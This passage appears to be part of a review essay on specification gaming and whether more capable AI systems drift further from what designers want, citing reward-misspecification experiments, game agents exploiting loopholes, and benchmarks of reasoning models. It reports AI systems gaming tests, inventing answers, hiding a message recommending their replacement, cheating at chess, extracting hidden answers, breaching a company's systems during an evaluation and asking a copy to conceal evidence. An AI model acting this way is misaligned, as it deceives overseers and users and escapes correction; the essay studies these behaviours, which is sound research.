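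Shah and colleagues classify the X-ray network as a case of goal misgeneralisation, with "detect hospital" as the goal it learned. Its low score elsewhere supports this classification. But the network also fits D'Amour and colleagues' idea of structural failure, because recognising the hospital raised its score. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, earned exactly as much in training by going right as by going for the coin.

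### When the data are part of the specification

One objection to this distinction is that, in the wide sense of "specification" that Krakovna and colleagues use, "wrong learning" is just another name for an incomplete specification. On this view, whoever always put the coin in the same place in CoinRun specified the task badly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead calls the goal in CoinRun correctly specified, because the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin. It also allows that a system can both have an imperfect objective and generalise badly from it.

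The two positions differ mainly in how they use the word "specification". Shah and colleagues distinguish incorrect feedback from feedback that is correct but fits several goals. This distinction matters even if we call both faults bad specification, because the designer has to know which part of the specification to change.

Training a system on the situations where it went wrong, while keeping the same objective, can help show whether the fault lay in the objective or in what the system learned. The CoinRun agent improved when researchers moved a few of the coins during training, and the X-ray networks lost their shortcut when the data had the same rate of pneumonia for both hospitals. More training would only make the boat better at circling, and more clips from the same camera would not help people judge the robot hand. KataGo is a less clear case because training on ring positions reduced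 its losses, but new adversaries kept finding other rings that beat it.

The asthma model is the only case in the table that belongs on both sides. Death was a sensible label to predict. If the records had included enough asthmatic patients treated at home, the model would have learned how dangerous asthma is from the same label and error measure. In that sense, the problem was in the data. But nobody could ethically collect such records, and more data of the existing kind would only have confirmed the dangerous rule, so someone had to change the question or correct the model by hand.

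Occasionally designers have not fully decided what they want. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. They call this goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines. Training did not indicate whether colour or shape mattered, so no score can show which choice was wrong until somebody decides which of the two the agent should have followed.

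Designers also have to think of the missing situations before they can add them. Shah and colleagues point out that countless features of the world stay fixed during training. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking restaurants during it, when she wants video calls. One of their suggestions is to keep many models that fit the training data and ask a person whenever the models give different answers. This might have helped with the retina networks, whose results differed on images from the new camera. It would have been less useful in CoinRun if the models differed only in their random seeds, because the agents would probably all have run past the coin.

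## Does greater capability bring behaviour closer to what designers want?

The strong claim is that the gap between measured performance and wanted behaviour widens as systems become more capable. If so, designers cannot rely on a more capable version to correct a fault in the objective or training. A fair test has to compare weaker and stronger systems that are otherwise alike, and few experiments make this comparison.

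### Nine faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how an agent's capability affects its behaviour when its reward is faulty. They used four simulated tasks: directing traffic, responding to an epidemic, controlling blood sugar and playing an Atari game. They wrote true rewards, which expressed what they wanted, and nine proxy rewards, each faulty in a known way. They trained agents on the proxies and scored them by both kinds of reward. To vary capability, they changed the size of the agent's network, the precision of its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of its training.

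Under five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned more proxy reward but less true reward. In one task, the agent controlled some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. Pan and colleagues wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. A small network let its cars merge, but a larger one held a car still on the slip road so that motorway traffic never had to slow down.

Invented numbers show why making a car wait to merge scored well. Ten cars each have 6 kilometres to drive. If the tenth car merges, all ten travel at 20 metres a second and arrive in 300 seconds. If it waits, the other nine travel at 25 metres a second and arrive in 240 seconds. The average speed while it waits is (9 × 25 + 0) ÷ 10 = 22.5 metres a second, an eighth higher than if it merges. But if the tenth car takes an hour to arrive, the average journey takes 576 seconds, nearly twice as long.

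Under four of the five proxies, the true reward fell abruptly once the agent reached a certain level of capability. The invented boat race described earlier shows how this can happen. With a finishing bonus of 1,300 points, a boat that needs 8 seconds per circle scores highest by finishing every race, while one that needs 7 seconds scores highest by never finishing.

These experiments are the best support for the strong claim, because the reward stayed the same while capability rose. But Pan and colleagues had made every proxy faulty on purpose, and under four of the nine the true reward still did not fall. The results therefore support the conditional version of the claim, that greater capability can, but doesn't always, widen the gap when the specification is already wrong. The agents were also small networks that knew only what they had learned in simulation. Sceptics expect better from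 systems that have learned from people and so have some grasp of what people intend.

### Two agents with a head start

Two game-playing agents described by Dharna and colleagues had this kind of advantage, and each still found a loophole.

Klissarov and colleagues (2024) used a language model's judgements of what looks like progress in the game NetHack to build a reward model, a program that gives each situation a numerical reward. They used these rewards to train an agent to find the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere on levels 4 to 9 of the dungeon. Earlier methods had often failed at this task. The agent succeeded in 40 per cent of its attempts, which nobody had achieved before.

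When the researchers looked at how the agent played, they saw that it spent its time on the first level hunting a monster called a yellow mold. Eating one makes the character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen appears to change at random at each step. Often, a nearby monster eventually looked like the Oracle. The program that awarded success checked only whether an Oracle appeared next to the character, so it counted this as finding her.

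The trick needs patience more than luck. Suppose that the game chooses evenly among 400 appearances. An agent that stands beside one monster for 400 steps will see the Oracle at least once with probability

1 − (399 ÷ 400)^400 ≈ 0.63

Earlier agents had not found this loophole. Klissarov and colleagues speculated that theirs did because the language model's guidance led it to explore more deeply and reach rarer parts of the game. This is plausible, since an agent has to find, kill and eat a particular monster before it can learn that doing so earns reward. However, the earlier methods also rewarded different intermediate steps, so greater capability may not be the whole explanation.

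The second agent played Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. A team at OpenAI first trained a network to imitate people in a huge collection of online videos, then used reinforcement learning to teach it tasks such as obtaining a diamond. The agent earned rewards when certain items appeared in its inventory. A glitch in the game let it make an item appear without crafting it, by selecting the item from the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment. Items produced this way were useless but still earned the reward. The agent collected its reward for a crafting table through the glitch, but without a real table it could not make even a wooden pickaxe.

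Another version of the agent, which had learned specifically from the opening minutes of human games, avoided this problem. People reliably make tables and simple tools in those minutes, and the OpenAI team thought this had given the agent a stronger habit of crafting properly. It could then go on to the more valuable items that need real tools.

Suppose each new item earns 1 point. An agent that can't yet make anything with a table gets 1 point for either a real table or a phantom one, and the phantom uses no wood. An agent that could use a real table to make ten more items would miss out on 10 points by making the phantom instead. In NetHack, greater capability probably helped the agent find a loophole, while in Minecraft the right kind of skill made one not worth using. The broader Minecraft network was trained on far more of the game and still used the loophole, so general knowledge was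 no substitute for skill at the first few steps.

### Reasoning models

Developers make reasoning models by training language models, mostly with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, to work through a problem at length before answering. This training makes them much better at mathematics and programming. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested whether it also makes them game their specifications more. They count an action as gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on some evaluation. They used eight settings:

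| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Leaving out the link to a rating form more often for angry customers than for friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding a message that recommends replacing the assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Easy programming problems | Passing every test, including one that is wrong |
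| Hard programming problems | The same, with harder problems |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt says will score well |
| Multiple choice, action rewarded | Choosing an undesirable action that the prompt says will earn a high reward |

In the customer-service and email settings, the gaming rate is the difference between two rates. For example, a model that leaves out the rating link for 30 per cent of angry customers and 10 per cent of friendly ones has a gaming rate of 20 per cent. The researchers count a negative difference as zero, so a model that treated both groups alike would still average slightly above zero by chance. Very low rates in these two settings are therefore weak evidence of gaming.

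The tested models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, and xAI's Grok 4. All of them gamed at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 gamed most often, and the two Claude models least often.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models with public parameters. In each pair, the second model was made by training the first further. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32 per cent between two versions of OLMo 3 Think and by 56 per cent from DeepSeek V3 to R1. The rises from Mistral Medium 3 to Magistral 1.2 and from Qwen 2.5 32B to QwQ-32B were larger, and one of them reached 170 per cent. The first OLMo model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of other reasoning models, which may explain why its pair differed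 least.

Gaming increased by an average of 301 per cent in the coding settings, which here include data entry, and 43 per cent in the others. Coding problems are a large part of reasoning training, so the models may have learned some of their tricks there. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell how much of the gaming came from tricks that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that training produces. They also noticed that models without reasoning training sometimes made too little progress in the more complicated settings to be able to game them. Part of the increase therefore reflects new ability and need not mean that the models had become more inclined to game.

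Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found a larger difference between two related models, with DeepSeek-V3 exploiting loopholes in 0.6 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. The two share a design and their initial training on text, but V3 then learned mainly from examples of good answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's lack of training on such examples may account for as much of the gap as its reinforcement learning.

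Giving the same model more time to reason is a cleaner test, because its parameters don't change, and it gives weak support to the strong claim. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models this way, raising the limit for three of them from 2,480 to 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). All six gamed more overall when they reasoned longer, but for three of them the margins of error overlapped. Every model also gamed less with more reasoning on at least one task. The Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales when they reasoned longer, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. With no reasoning at all, the Claude models gamed at least as much as at any other level.

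In the best-known example of gaming by reasoning models, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), of the research group Palisade, told models to win against a strong chess program. Reasoning models such as o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 often cheated without any hint that they should, while older language models tended to cheat only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, judges that this one measures specification gaming reasonably well, but urges caution about how fully it covers the behaviour and whether the result applies to other situations. The setup also favours cheating unusually strongly, because a model can hardly win honestly.

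### How much cheating changes a measure of capability

Capability can be hard to measure when the system being tested cheats. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

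METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, about 24 times the first estimate.

The same results can give different time horizons depending on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 50 hours, and it solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 60 per cent (three out of five) if the evaluator excludes the tasks where it cheated. The time horizon is therefore below 50 hours by the first method and above it by the other two. METR considers none of its three estimates robust. It inferred from other benchmarks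 and the long-term trend that the model it tested was not far ahead of rival models.

This complicates any test of the strong claim. Capability as defined earlier includes results obtained by cheating, so the highest estimate is the one that fits the definition. But cheating more will then by itself make a model look more capable, and researchers who plotted cheating against capability would find that the two rise together even if the models' honest skill had not changed. A fair comparison has to measure skill on tasks where cheating is impossible, or count only honest successes.

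More serious incidents followed in 2026. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber-security evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded in an August report that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Both cases involve very capable systems, but neither includes a comparison with weaker models under the same conditions.

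### Being able to game and tending to game

A system games its specification only if it finds a workable loophole and then uses it. If f is the probability that it finds one, and u the probability that it uses a loophole it has found, the rate of gaming is

f × u

A more capable model should usually find loopholes in more tasks, but it may or may not exploit a larger share of those it finds. Suppose a weak model finds a loophole in 10 tasks out of 100 and exploits 80 per cent of them, or 8. A stronger model that finds loopholes in 60 tasks will exploit 48 if that share stays the same, but only 6 if its developers have reduced it to 10 per cent.

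Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, collected figures that help to separate the two. They planted loopholes in 21 text games, such as a hidden file containing the solution, and had software record whenever a model used one. They also measured how often each model won when it did not cheat, which is a rough guide to its honest skill. Five of their 12 models show the range:

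| Model | Runs with cheating | Games won without cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 58.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 28.5% | 50.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.0% | 39.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 played about equally well, but GLM-5.1 cheated nearly three times as often. Gemma played far worse than Claude and cheated about as much. Across all 12 models, the correlation between playing strength and cheating is only about 0.3, and it nearly disappears without Gemma, the weakest player. These figures show little sign that better players cheated more, as we would expect if capability by itself drove cheating.

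The measure is crude because it counts a model as cheating as soon as it reads a hidden file, even if it was only exploring and nobody had told it not to read the file. A model's wins without cheating may also come mostly from easier games. But these flaws could explain the gap between GLM-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only if they affected the two models very differently.

A model that rarely exploits loopholes in a benchmark may still behave badly on harder tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never exploited a loophole in Thaman's benchmark, but it attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks, so its true rate could easily be a few per cent. Models with rates near zero on the standard tasks also exploited loopholes more often on harder versions. Roth and colleagues likewise found that most models cheated more on three puzzles as the puzzles became harder.

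Instructions can also change how often a model cheats without changing its ability. When Roth and colleagues told models to follow the rules, cheating fell, and it fell further when they explicitly forbade it, though it did not stop. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference overall, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under such threats. In the study of eight settings, telling models not to use a particular trick reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely gamed before. Invalid sales almost disappeared, but gaming fell less in the programming settings. Those instructions named the exact trick, and in practice a user would seldom know which one to forbid.

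Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried giving models an alternative to gaming impossible tasks, such as permission to skip the task or stop. This greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, but overall it had no effect on the others or slightly increased their rates. In data entry it worked for nearly every model, with Grok's rate falling to 7 per cent and every other model's to below 3 per cent. The models could still invent an answer, so the change must have made them less likely to do so. This also suggests that some gaming that looks like an attempt to score well is a response to a task that offers no honest way to finish.

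Training can also increase the tendency to game objectives. The review of evidence on loss of control describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to do so. This happened in less than 1 per cent of cases, but further training against gaming did not eliminate it.

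Low rates of misbehaviour could also mean that a model has learned to avoid detection. For this reason, METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less than GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since more dangerous tendencies would probably have shown up too. However, OpenAI reported that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Software that records every use of a planted loophole, such as Roth and colleagues', is less vulnerable to concealment, but it cannot record the use of other loopholes.

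### When honest work is within reach

Greater capability can also narrow the gap directly, because a system that can do what its designers want has less need of a loophole. Newer face-recognition algorithms, for example, may simply make fewer errors. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, looked for a similar improvement in agents that write software. They set 30 tasks, from a small program that reads data files to a complete operating system. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. Zhao and colleagues kept back a second set, which checked whether the features worked together as the written instructions required. They measured

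gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models passed more of the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller, although no model's gap was zero. By this measure, test performance and wanted behaviour moved closer together as capability rose, which is the opposite of what the strong claim predicts.

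But a gap can come from ordinary mistakes as well as from gaming. One agent that was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, plainly gamed the visible tests by producing 2,900 lines that looked up memorised answers to them. An agent that tried to write two database features properly but failed to make them work together would also have a gap, and weaker models probably make more such mistakes. The result is therefore better evidence that stronger models do better work than that they are less inclined to game. The better work may matter more to somebody who needs a working database.

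In the same experiments, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. People who give stronger models larger programs to write may therefore see no improvement. When Zhao and colleagues let agents keep revising their programs against the visible tests, the gap did not reliably close, and the worst gaps often widened. Greater capability therefore narrowed the gap when it came from a better model, but sometimes widened it when it came from more revision. More revision optimises further against the same visible tests, as longer training did in Pan and colleagues' work, whereas a better model may also understand more of what the tests leave out.

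Designers can also repair the tests. Thaman made simple changes to the tasks, such as removing the models' access to files they did not need, and exploitation fell by 88 per cent with no drop in task success. A more capable model can't exploit a loophole that designers have removed, though it may be better at finding others.

### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. If he is right, high intelligence does not guarantee that a system will want good things.

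The evidence from current models fits the thesis, but only over a narrow range of capability. Models of similar skill game their objectives at very different rates, and some of the most capable still cheat in ways their developers have tried to prevent. At the levels reached so far, skill evidently does not automatically make a model behave as its designers want.

These experiments are still far from a test of Bostrom's thesis. It covers every possible agent, including ones far more intelligent than any that exist, while researchers have studied a few dozen models trained in similar ways on similar text. The experiments also measure behaviour, which may not reveal a final goal. A model that invents a summary when it can't skip the task, but skips the task when allowed to, doesn't obviously have a fixed goal of scoring highly. A philosopher who thinks that very high intelligence would bring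 moral understanding, and with it the motive to act well, could accept every result described here.

The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a gain in intelligence need not move a system's goals towards or away from what its designers want. The thesis therefore doesn't support the strong claim, though people sometimes treat it as if it did. It fits better with the conditional version, because a system that already has the wrong goal will probably pursue it more effectively as it becomes more capable. Whether a system has the wrong goal would then depend on how people trained it.
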